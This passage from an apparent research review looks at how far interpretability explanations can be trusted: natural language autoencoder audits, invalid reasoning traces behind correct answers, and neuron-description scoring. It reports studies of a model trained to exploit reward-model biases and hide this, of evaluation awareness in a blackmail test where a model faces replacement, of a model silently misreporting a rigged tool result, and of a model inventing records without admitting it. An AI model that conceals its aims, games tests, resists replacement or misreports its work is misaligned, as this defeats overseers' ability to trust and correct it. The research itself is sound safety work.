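The same team also tested whether NLAs help with a complete investigation of a model, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Researchers had first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score an AI's responses during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

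The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it won if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the target's training data. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for studying model internals. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, ran the NLA on the response and found explanations in which the habit was described as a known reward-model bias. The NLA started from the target's weights and was trained only on generic text, so the idea must have come from those weights or from the target's activations.

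The advantage is large in relative terms, but auditors with an NLA still lost at least 85 per cent of these games. They did not find significantly more of the individual habits than auditors without one. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer mentioned some habits but never the idea that connected them. When the auditor could search the text from the first stage of training, a plain search often found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit. False claims also do little harm in this game, because an auditor can follow up a dozen wrong leads and still win. They would be a much bigger problem for a monitor that had to act on each explanation as it arrived.

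### Themes, names and quotations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the Opus 4.6 NLA with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, sorting claims by specificity into themes, entities and details. A theme might be that the text is about Joseon dynasty records, an entity a Korean historical figure named Jungjong, and a detail a quotation. According to Zhang and Turner, the source text supported 64 per cent of themes, 28 per cent of entities and 24 per cent of details. Most of the false claims, like the one about the Joseon annals, were still somewhat related to the text.

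A smaller experiment in the post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* is consistent with this. A judge found no support for about 90 per cent of the names, numbers and quotations from an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. That NLA reached an FVE of only 0.41, so the result may not apply to better NLAs.

Details can be more informative than themes even though they are right less often. Suppose that a theme fits one text in 20 and a detail fits one in 1,000. A verbalizer that guessed blindly would be right about the theme 5 per cent of the time and about the detail 0.1 per cent of the time. If it is actually right about the theme 64 per cent of the time and about the detail 24 per cent, it beats blind guessing by a factor of about 13 on the theme and 240 on the detail. Many details taken together can therefore be excellent evidence, although any one of them is probably wrong.

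### Why the audits disagree about training

False claims stayed about as common while the Claude NLAs trained. In NLAs for open models, though, Lek and colleagues saw confabulation rise by up to 11 percentage points during training, and Zhang and Turner saw the share of true claims fall. Bazzani and Mossing, working with Qwen3-8B, report that all their evaluations, including the accuracy of claims about the text, improved over the first 100 rounds, and that some then levelled off or declined.

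Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for claims that are verifiably false, while Lek and colleagues also count claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose an explanation starts with four supported claims, four contradicted ones and two that are neither. Training then adds four more that are neither, perhaps guesses about the author or the date. The confabulation rate of Lek and colleagues would rise from 60 to 71 per cent, but the share of false claims among those the source supports or contradicts would stay at 50 per cent. The same explanations would therefore show a rising rate in one study and a constant rate in the other.

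Definitions cannot explain everything, because Zhang and Turner also told their judge to skip claims it could not check. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave partial credit for partly correct claims and none for nonsense. The writing in NLA explanations gets worse during training, so an increase in garbled claims may account for part of the fall. Worse writing also contributes to the headline correlation reported by Lek and colleagues (0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model), because they correlate FVE with an index that averages confabulation and writing defects.

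The size of the target model doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because Bazzani and Mossing found early improvement in a model about as small as those in the other two open-model studies. The teams also used different models to write the warm-start summaries, and different amounts of text. These choices can matter as much as the trend itself. Lek and colleagues trained their own NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's settings but with summaries from another model, and its confabulation rate was 83.7 per cent, nine points below that of the released version. Applying one judge and one definition to saved versions of both the Claude NLAs and the open ones would show how much of the disagreement is real.

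The audits agree more about the share of claims that are true than about the trend. Zhang and Turner's judge rated 7.6 per cent of the claims in their finished NLA as true, and Lek and colleagues' judge found support for 7.4 per cent of the claims in the released NLA for the same target model. The audits used different NLAs, texts and judges, so the figures are this close partly by luck, but both judges are unlikely to be far wrong in the same direction.

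### Which claims deserve more trust

Anthropic's researchers read explanations for their themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and look for independent evidence before relying on either. They focus on themes because of the support rates. To test whether repetition is informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim in the final token's explanation. They found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

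Repetition helps if the verbalizer recovers true facts consistently but makes up a fresh guess each time it lacks one. Suppose that 24 per cent of detailed claims are true, that a true one reappears at a neighbouring token 80 per cent of the time and that a false one reappears 20 per cent of the time. A claim that does reappear is then true with probability:

(0.24 × 0.8) / (0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.2) = 0.56

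A claim that is repeated once in the explanations of neighbouring activations is more than twice as likely to be true, but the chance is still not much above 50%. Further repetitions add less, because neighbouring activations are similar and a verbalizer may draw the same wrong conclusion from all of them. For example, a verbalizer that writes "labrador" for every dog would repeat the mistake at every token about a dog of another breed. If false claims recur as often as true ones, repetition is not evidence that a claim is true.

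A repeated claim also isn't necessarily true of the text, because it may reflect only what the model represents. The claim that the user was a native Russian speaker, for example, had no support in the text but recurred because the model kept representing the user that way. This makes repetition more useful to someone looking for bugs.

In another case, the researchers considered where a claim appeared. They asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to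 deceive. A separate method, which traces the internal features that contribute to an output, confirmed that the model computed 491 in advance and gave this more weight than the tool's result. The interpretation of the deception claims, however, rests only on where they appeared.

### What the source text cannot settle

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the judge, Haiku 4.5, as generally reliable but say that it sometimes puts claims in the wrong category. Random errors would be more likely to blur the difference between themes and details than to create it. A more serious problem is that the judge compares the explanation with the text, while the explanation is supposed to describe the activation.

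*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested existing NLAs on twelve models trained with other researchers' methods to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The NLAs, which were made for the original models and not trained further, named the secret word at between 14 and 27 per cent of positions. The word was part of what the models had learned to conceal, so an auditor would want an explanation to name it. But a judge with only a transcript that never contains the word would mark the claim as unsupported.

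A strict comparison with the text can count a useful claim as false when a model has made something up. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented the missing record and did not admit it. Some explanations of its activations referred to "mock license records". This was the most useful phrase in the explanation, but it would be counted as false because the transcript presents the records as genuine.

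A confabulation rate counts both invented details and correct reports of things the model never put into words. On ordinary web text, invented details are probably the majority, because the model has little to conceal and the errors are often wrong names and quotations. In a safety test, the proportion could be quite different, and no one can work it out from the total.

Lek and colleagues leave out claims about the model, which makes the false-claim rate easier to interpret but restricts it to claims that matter less. Denamganaï argues that a monitor with access to a model's internals can outperform one that reads just the transcript only on questions the transcript leaves open, and comparing an explanation with the transcript can't settle those questions. Šekrst and Geld make the same complaint about the advice to confirm explanations by other means, which they consider soundest where people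 need it least. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme or a sum, but they know the right answer about a hidden goal only in models where they planted the goal themselves.

Claims about how the model would have behaved with a different prompt can be checked. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked and a final one with a wrong option marked. They then removed the last mark and asked again to establish whether it had caused the model's wrong answer. A judge tried to tell from the NLA's explanation which errors the mark had caused. The judge's performance improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If they are right, more accurate claims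 about the text would not help explanations identify causes.

### Whether a model thinks it is in a test

One practical example is the dispute over *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every safety check and still be dangerous in use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

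To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader read their explanations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 explanations. Anthropic reports awareness by this measure in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding and on 26 per cent of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Awareness exceeded 5 per cent on ten of the sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's responses never mentioned a suspicion of being tested.

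Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team changed conditions that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure followed. They did this in three ways:

1. They compared evaluations with real use. Measured awareness was higher on the evaluations.
2. They altered the model's activations directly. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was undergoing testing and on a matched prompt without that statement. Adding the difference raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
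3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. A formal chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just analysed a sample in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model does not voice. They use the measure only to compare conditions, and do not take 20 per cent to mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens usually missed the short passage where it did so.

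Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks whether the model is being tested or used for real, but they deny that the three experiments show that this state is a belief. A state that represents how artificial a prompt is, or that it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond the same way.

Their objection is strong for the first and third experiments, because evaluations differ from real use in format and the rewriting deliberately removed that format. It is weaker for the second, where a statement about testing, rather than a benchmark's format, changed the activations. Even there, the activations could represent testing as a topic without representing that the model itself is being tested. One of the team's own results suggests that the measure can fail to distinguish these. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, the measure marked two as aware,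 and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The way the measure combines explanations makes it sensitive to occasional false claims. If each of the 50 explanations independently has a probability *f* of mentioning a test, the probability of marking the transcript as aware is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>50</sup>

A result of 26 per cent requires an *f* of only 0.6 per cent, and 16 per cent requires 0.35 per cent. The low rate on ordinary conversations shows that the NLA rarely mentions a test when nothing in the text suggests one. But its false claims tend to stay close to the theme of the text, and "this is a benchmark" is close to the theme of a benchmark question. A small number of such guesses could produce results this large even if the model didn't believe it was being tested.

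The suspicion of being in a test might also come from the verbalizer. Li and colleagues found that models which describe another model's activations often answer from their own knowledge when it differs from the other model's. The Opus 4.6 verbalizer is a copy of a model that may recognize well-known benchmarks, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a single activation gives it little material for inferring that there is a test. They prefer using the verbalizer to asking the target model afterwards whether it was in a test, because the target model could then combine clues that it had not combined while responding, and might not answer honestly.

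Other methods face the same objection. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations without producing text and so cannot confabulate. For each model in the study, the best probe scored a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. Random probes did not, so the separation is not a general property of activations. However, the evaluation prompts came from sets of maths problems and trick questions, while the deployment prompts came from real chats, so a probe could tell them apart by subject and format alone.

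An experiment that varied belief, format and topic separately would be more informative. An exam question that a student pastes into a chat looks like a benchmark but is not a test of the model. A developer's request for help designing an evaluation brings up testing as a topic. A third prompt could be a realistic request that doesn't look like a benchmark or mention testing, but that the model has good reason to think is staged. If the measure follows the model's belief, it should be high only for the third prompt.

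## Correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning steps

A chain of thought is easier to check than a description of an activation, because readers can check each step against the problem. They can tell, without knowing the model's internal state, that 25 per cent of 40 is not 12. When researchers have checked chains of thought that led to correct answers, the share containing errors has ranged from almost none to half, depending on the model, the difficulty of the problems and what counts as an error.

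### Audits of written solutions

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, collected 1,000 solutions to math problems from the open model Qwen3-8B, with its longer "thinking" mode off. A second model judged every step. The table covers the 997 solutions for which they report results.

| Solution | Number of solutions | Steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
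| Right answer, all steps right | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, at least one wrong step | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong answer, all steps right | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, at least one wrong step | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

In solutions with the right answer, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong, while 49.9 per cent of the steps in solutions with the wrong answer were right. Rewarding only the final answer would therefore encourage 350 wrong steps and discourage 1,622 right ones, so Xie and colleagues then designed rewards for individual steps.

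Solutions with right answers were still more likely to be free of errors. Half of them had no wrong step, compared with 3 per cent of those with wrong answers. The errors were also concentrated in certain solutions. Solutions with right answers had five steps on average, so if each step had an independent 18.2 per cent chance of being wrong, about 63 per cent of these solutions would contain an error, but only 50 per cent did. On 30 problems from a harder competition, the same model got only four answers right, and the judge found no wrong step in any of the four. Four solutions are too few to show a difference, but the rate of one in two may not hold for other problems.

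The 18 wrong answers with no wrong step are odd, because a complete chain of correct steps should end in the correct answer. Some of these solutions may have been cut off by a length limit, or the judge may have missed an error. The judge's prompt also included the correct answer, which could have influenced its verdicts.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models found errors in 237 solutions to physics problems, once without the correct answer and once with it. When a solution's answer was wrong, giving the judges the correct one raised the share of solutions they faulted by 30 percentage points. When the answer was right but a step was false, the share fell from about 52 per cent to about 44, a change that could be noise. The judges also faulted about a third of the sound solutions when they were not given the correct answer, and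 about a quarter when they were. The figure of 18.2 per cent could therefore be too low, because judges miss many false steps behind right answers, or too high, because they also report errors that do not exist.

### Which wrong steps matter

Yeadon and colleagues made their own count of errors in solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered 79 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. A step counted as an error if it committed to a false claim about the problem, the physics or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it or leaving out a proof did not count as an error, but a false claim made along the way did.

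Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step, or 16 per cent. The team sorted these solutions by what the error did to the argument:

- In eight, the model made the error on a path that it abandoned, or repaired it before the conclusion.
- In seven, the error was in a side claim that the answer did not need.
- In seven, it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra too small to change the answer.
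- In two, the argument for the answer itself failed.

One of the two failed arguments concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the question asked whether the last of three quantities (μ, *a*<sub>2</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>) goes up or down. The model answered "down" because it argued that *a*<sub>2</sub>, an amplitude, decreases, but the last quantity is *f*<sub>2</sub>, a resonance frequency. The answer was still right because the mute's added mass also lowers *f*<sub>2</sub>. The other question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain kind lie below 14. The model claimed that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice. The two it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so its count of three was correct.

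In 22 of the 24 solutions, the wrong step was harmless or the model corrected it later. Such errors matter little to someone who wants only the answer, but they matter more to someone reading the solution to learn physics, who could learn a false claim even when the answer does not depend on it. The exact count is uncertain because the two groups of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79 per cent of cases, and the lead author decided the labels for 16 of the 24.

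*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that models often try a wrong approach and then start again with a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument, but an automated grader that judged all the attempts together scored some fully correct final proofs close to zero. Neither method is wrong, because the human graders measure whether the model found a proof, while a score that includes every attempt is closer to the share of true claims in the whole text.

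In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took problems from a competition benchmark that normally scores only the final answer. They kept the models' solutions that had the right answer and had people with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad or its national selection rounds grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores for final answers, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by 8 per cent and o3's by almost 30 per cent.

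Disagreements between graders suggest that each was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, which could explain much of Gemini's loss but not o3's. The grading rules also limited how much a proof could leave out, so some of the invalid proofs may be incomplete but contain no false statements. Across the whole collection, more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included only 114 admissions that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of them came from o3.

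Training on final answers reduces flawed reasoning but does not eliminate it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B with a reward for correct final answers and had a smaller model check each reasoning trace several times. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose throughout training. Late in training, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning.

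### Traces that a program can check

All these figures depend on a judge's reading of ordinary prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using iGSM, a collection of artificial school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities depend on which others, so a second program can check every step of a model's trace.

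One problem reads, in simplified form:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

Numbers in iGSM start again from 0 after 22, so 39 becomes 16. The correct trace ignores the walruses and has five steps:

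1. Ilea per manatee = 18
2. Manatees per marsh = 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee = manatees per marsh = 21
4. Organs per manatee = salivary glands + ilea = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per marsh = organs per manatee × manatees per marsh = 16 × 21 = 14

A trace is valid if it defines every quantity before using it, uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes in each step, contains no arithmetic errors, and ends with the quantity in the question.

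Suppose the fourth step adds the number of manatees per marsh, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea. The two swapped numbers are both 21, so the result is still 16 and the final answer is still 14. But the trace now contains the nonsensical claim that the organs in one manatee consist of its ilea and all the manatees in the marsh. The arithmetic is correct, so the error can only be found by comparing the trace with the problem.

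Puduppully and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid traces with no unnecessary steps, for problems that needed up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on problems of up to 23 operations, with 4,096 problems at each level. The table shows results for their main model. The second and fourth rows follow from their published counts.

| Operations needed | 15 | 20 | 23 |
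|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Traces that are invalid | 1.2% | 19.8% | 57.6% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid traces with a correct answer | 41% | 32% | 32% |

Correct answers almost always come with a valid trace on problems of a familiar length, but nearly a third of correct answers on the hardest problems come with an invalid one. Training for twice as long made little difference.

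At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. Of these traces, 366 had faults that a reader could find without looking at the problem, mostly because the program could not parse them. The other 384, or 51 per cent, passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong quantity, and the answer survived in one of four ways:

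- In 234 traces, the step still produced the right number, usually because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, as in the manatee example.
- In 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong number by zero.
- In 20, the wrong number fed into the answer, which came out right anyway.
- In 4, the trace never used the wrong number again.

In a problem about zoos, the model's error canceled out. The model counted 15 animals in one park instead of 6. A later quantity was 5 more than this count, and the answer was 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 whatever the count, so the model still got the right answer.

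### Why harder problems weaken the evidence

A short formula explains why the share of correct answers with invalid traces rises. Let *p* be the probability that a trace is valid, α the chance of a correct answer after a valid trace, and β the chance after an invalid one. Then:

share of correct answers with an invalid trace = (1 − *p*)β / (*p*α + (1 − *p*)β)

At 23 operations, *p* is 0.42, α is 0.94 and β is 0.32, which gives the 31.6 per cent in the table. At 20 operations, α and β are nearly the same, but *p* is 0.80 and the share is only 7.5 per cent. The share rises because invalid traces become more common as problems get harder, while the proportion of them that end in the right answer stays at about a third.

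Wen and colleagues use the same quantities to explain why outcome rewards improve reasoning. As long as α is greater than β, sound traces receive more reward on average, so training makes them more likely. They acknowledge that this condition can fail when a wrong rule happens to give right answers.

The value of β is probably higher in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics. iGSM has only 23 possible numbers, so two different quantities often have the same value. Multiplying by zero also erases any earlier mistake, and about 15 per cent of the problems have the answer 0. The models are very small by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to leading systems. On the other hand, the program does not check how a step combines its quantities, so it passes some faulty traces. In one, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard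 and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile.

These models learned only from valid traces, and nothing in their training rewarded concealment, yet their correct answers became less reliable evidence of valid reasoning as soon as the problems were longer than those in training. The direction of this change should carry over even if its size does not, so a developer who has checked a model's traces on routine problems can't assume that they are equally sound on difficult ones.

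### Omitted influences and contradictory verdicts

Whether a trace is faithful is a separate question, and researchers often test it by putting a hint in the prompt. Puduppully and colleagues cite work by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models' traces omitted important influences on their answers.

As in the earlier example about Rome and New York, an omission of this kind does not make any statement in the trace false, and all four iGSM checks could still pass. But when the hint points to a wrong answer and the model argues for it step by step, a complete argument must contain a false claim or a step that does not follow. Studies of hints therefore measure omissions, and they reveal false claims only if someone also checks the steps.

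Contradictory answers are more direct evidence of error. If a model argues in one conversation that river A is longer than river B, and in another that B is longer than A, at least one argument must be faulty, although the contradiction does not show which.

Yeadon and colleagues produced contradictions like this by giving judges 50 sound solutions and telling them that a wrong answer was the correct one. The share of solutions that the judges faulted rose by 58 percentage points. In 199 cases, a judge passed a solution when given the true answer but faulted the same solution when given the false one. In 165 of these, the judge placed the supposed error in a reasoning step instead of the conclusion. According to the team's labels, there was no such error, so the judges were making false claims about particular steps, not just reporting that two answers differed.

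Telling judges that a solution's wrong answer was correct made them overlook errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge had correctly identified the first false step without being given an answer to compare with. The judges passed 98 of these solutions when told that the wrong answer was correct, but only two when given the true answer.

A judge may reasonably trust an answer that the prompt describes as correct. The judges could also reply only with a verdict, a step number and a confidence level, so they had nowhere to say what had influenced them. The experiment is therefore evidence of false claims, not of a failure to disclose influences. It also shows that a precise criticism, such as "the error is in step 4", may come from information that has nothing to do with step 4.

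### What an invalid trace says about the computation

Even a valid trace can give the wrong impression of how a model works. The iGSM models rarely calculated quantities they did not need, and the researchers who created iGSM took this as a sign of planning. But in every training problem, the question was about the last quantity in the chain, so a model that always worked towards the end of the chain would look just as selective.

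Puduppully and colleagues tested this by keeping a problem's text but asking about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, they might ask only for the salivary glands. When the model added unnecessary steps, it usually worked towards the original question, for example by calculating the organs, and almost never counted the walruses. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems whose traces included unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, or from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent in problems with more irrelevant sentences. They conclude that the short traces come from the way the problems pose their questions. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because over 90 per cent of the traces still contained only necessary steps after the question changed.

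A model may also have reasoned soundly even when its trace is invalid. In one iGSM trace, the model had to multiply a number of woodpeckers by the number of organs in each woodpecker, which was 0. It never worked out that second number in the trace. It wrote the symbol for another quantity, whose value was 13, in the formula, but used the correct value, 0, in the calculation. The model may have calculated the right value internally and written the wrong symbol, or it may have guessed, since 0 comes up often in these problems.

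Puduppully and colleagues do not try to decide between such explanations, and say that their experiments do not measure faithfulness. They did train one model to answer without writing a trace. It did well on short problems, but on problems with 23 operations it was right only 17.7 per cent of the time, barely better than always answering 0. The model that wrote traces was right 58 per cent of the time. Writing the steps therefore helps the model a great deal on long problems, even though more than half of its traces are not valid derivations. Some models trained on deliberately scrambled traces also benefit from writing them.

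## Neuron and feature descriptions that predict activity but misdescribe it

A description of a neuron is easier to check than a description of a whole activation, because a neuron's activity is a single number. If the description is "days of the week", researchers can run the model on sentences with and without days of the week and record when the neuron fires. The usual scoring methods do only part of this check, because they use texts that seldom reveal a description's mistakes. A description can therefore score highly even when much of what it implies is false.

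### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a small language model by current standards, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that make a neuron fire strongly, with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description.
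2. GPT-4 receives only the description and ten excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron's activity, and 0 means they have no linear relationship to it. Five of the ten excerpts contain the neuron's strongest activations and five are random. This mixture saves money because a neuron may stay inactive through hundreds of random excerpts.

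In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also warns that even high-scoring descriptions capture only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Errors in the highest-scoring descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as the claim that the neuron fires on everything it covers and on nothing else. To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each one into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether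 the description covered them. This gave two measures:

- precision = the share of words covered by the description on which the neuron fires
- recall = the share of words on which the neuron fires that the description covers

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, giving an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions were informative. But the neurons did not fire on about a third of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and half of the words they fired on did not fit the descriptions.

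Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between the simulation score and F1 was about −0.1, so researchers can't find the accurate descriptions by picking the highest scores. The score may still be useful across all neurons, because the simulation scores in this sample all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict standard for descriptions based on a neuron's strongest responses.

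### How a half-wrong description gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with a short calculation. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and that its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is false. The five excerpts with the strongest activations all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. The error can show up only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random excerpts. If a share *n* of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability of this is:

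1 − (1 − *n*)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5*n*

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the probability that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the description can get a perfect score, provided that "2001" isn't in the top five excerpts either. A sample would need about 693 random excerpts to have an even chance of including "2001". The test by Huang and colleagues takes its examples from the description itself, so about half of them would contain "2001" and precision would be 0.5.

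The false half of this description would lower the score if the test included text for which it predicts the wrong activity, whereas an NLA's reconstructor can learn to ignore the sentence about the Norwegian newspaper.

### Too broad, too narrow or merely correlated

There are three main ways a description can misstate when a neuron fires. A 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI uses the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The last row of the table adds a hypothetical description based on the kind of text where these phrases might often appear.

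| Error | Example description | What is wrong | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "The word 'stop'" | The unit is silent on "bus stop" | New texts that fit the description (precision) |
| Too narrow | "'Stop' after 'don't'" | The unit also fires on "won't stop" | Texts from the unit's whole range of activity (recall) |
| Correlated but wrong | "Messages of encouragement" | The unit responds to the phrase, not the encouragement | Texts that separate the two, such as "the tap won't stop dripping" |

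Huang and colleagues found real examples of all three. Many precision errors came from descriptions that were too broad. The description "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was too narrow. When the researchers replaced each adjective in their test sentences with its opposite, such as "negligible" with "drastic", the neuron fired about as strongly as before. In a manual check of 100 descriptions with recall errors, at least six involved opposites. More often, the neuron also fired on a second, unrelated concept.

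The description "days of the week" was closer to a mere correlation. The neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the day names that failed to activate it did not have "on" before them. GPT-4 probably described the neuron in terms of days because "on" so often comes before one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts such descriptions as too broad, since the concept occurs in texts where the neuron does not fire. Precision falls as a result, but a researcher could not learn from low precision alone that the preposition matters. To find that out, the researcher would have to vary the day and the preposition separately in the test sentences.

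Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether 18 common scores can detect descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. They started with correct labels marking which inputs contain a concept. They removed half of the labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, and doubled the number of labels by adding them to random inputs to imitate one that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases.

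Only five of the 18 passed, including correlation when the researchers calculated it over a uniform sample. On that sample, it fell noticeably in over 99 per cent of cases for both kinds of error. On the mixture of top and random excerpts used in simulation scoring, it fell in 88 per cent of the narrow cases but only 60 per cent of the broad ones. The mixture therefore explains much of what Huang and colleagues found.

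Asking people whether a description fits a neuron's strongest inputs measures only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in vision models and had people label inputs from the whole activation range instead. They used an image model that needs little compute to choose the inputs that would most affect the correlation between the labels and the neuron's activity, then corrected for the bias this introduced. This cut the number of labels by a factor of about 30.

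### Adding text on which the feature is silent

Research has since moved from neurons to the *features* of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to express an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature should stand for one concept, and most fire very rarely.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a description as a way to sort texts by whether a feature fires on them. In *detection*, a model reads the description and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each text. In *fuzzing*, the model sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. For each feature, they used 100 texts that activated it, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest responses, and 100 random texts that did not. Both tests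 cost less than a fifth as much as simulation.

Sampling weak responses as well as strong ones makes it easier to detect descriptions that are too narrow. When the explaining model saw only the strongest examples of one feature, it described the feature as concerning buffers that separate or protect things. The feature also fired on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. A description based on the whole range of responses included these and raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. But the wider sample can also make a description worse. For a feature about food, it produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54, barely above chance. The description based on the strongest examples mentioned food and leftovers and reached 0.89.

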